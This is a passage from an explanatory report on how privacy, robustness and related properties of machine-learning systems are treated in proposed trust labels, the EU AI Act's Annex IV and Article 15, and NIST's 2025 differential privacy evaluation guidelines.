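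The third proposal is a trust label that rates a system on each of the three properties for buyers and regulators. This is the riskiest proposal, because labels leave out the assumptions needed to interpret the numbers. Buyers could easily read too much into them, as Cullen and colleagues fear with certificates, and developers could prepare for the test, as Luck and colleagues demonstrated. A label would need a link to the full threat model, fresh test data after the developer has committed to a model, and an expiry date, since the list of known attacks keeps growing. It should also allow a system to do well on all three properties, since the hospitals in the example don't need to follow Allouah and colleagues' advice to pick two and relax the third.

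### What the AI Act and NIST ask for

Allouah and colleagues write that the European Union's AI Act "explicitly mandates transparency in robustness and privacy trade-offs", but they cite the Commission's 2021 proposal, not the adopted law. The closest passage in the law is in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists what the technical documentation of a high-risk system must contain. Developers have to describe their decisions about "any possible trade-off" in the technical solutions they chose to meet the Act's requirements for such systems.

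That wording could cover a choice between privacy and robustness, but it doesn't mention either. The documentation is also meant for the authorities and the bodies that assess compliance, so it need not reach the public. Developers must declare their systems' accuracy to the organisations that use them, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The same article calls for measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and breaches of confidentiality, and for solutions that suit the system's risks and context. In effect, the Act allows relaxed threat models if the developer can justify them.

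These duties apply only to high-risk systems and have not yet taken effect. The *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for products that fall under existing EU safety laws. A diagnostic model that counts as a medical device would normally belong to the later group, while a phone keyboard would probably belong to neither.

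In March 2025, NIST in the United States published its final, voluntary *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025). They are meant to give buyers a consistent way to judge claims such as a vendor's promise that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. The guidelines arrange the things to check as a pyramid. The value of ε and the unit it protects are at the top, and they mean little unless the layers below are sound, down to how the organisation collects and secures the raw data. The guidelines also describe "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes that weaken a guarantee when the mathematics is turned into running software.

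A buyer who followed this advice would also ask about the unit of privacy and the security of the raw data, which the five-field form leaves out. Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary for businesses, adds that organisations must choose between central, local and hybrid trust models, and that a breach of the raw data can cancel the privacy guarantee. But the guidelines deal only with privacy, so a vendor could answer every question in them without saying whether a single malicious participant can corrupt the model.
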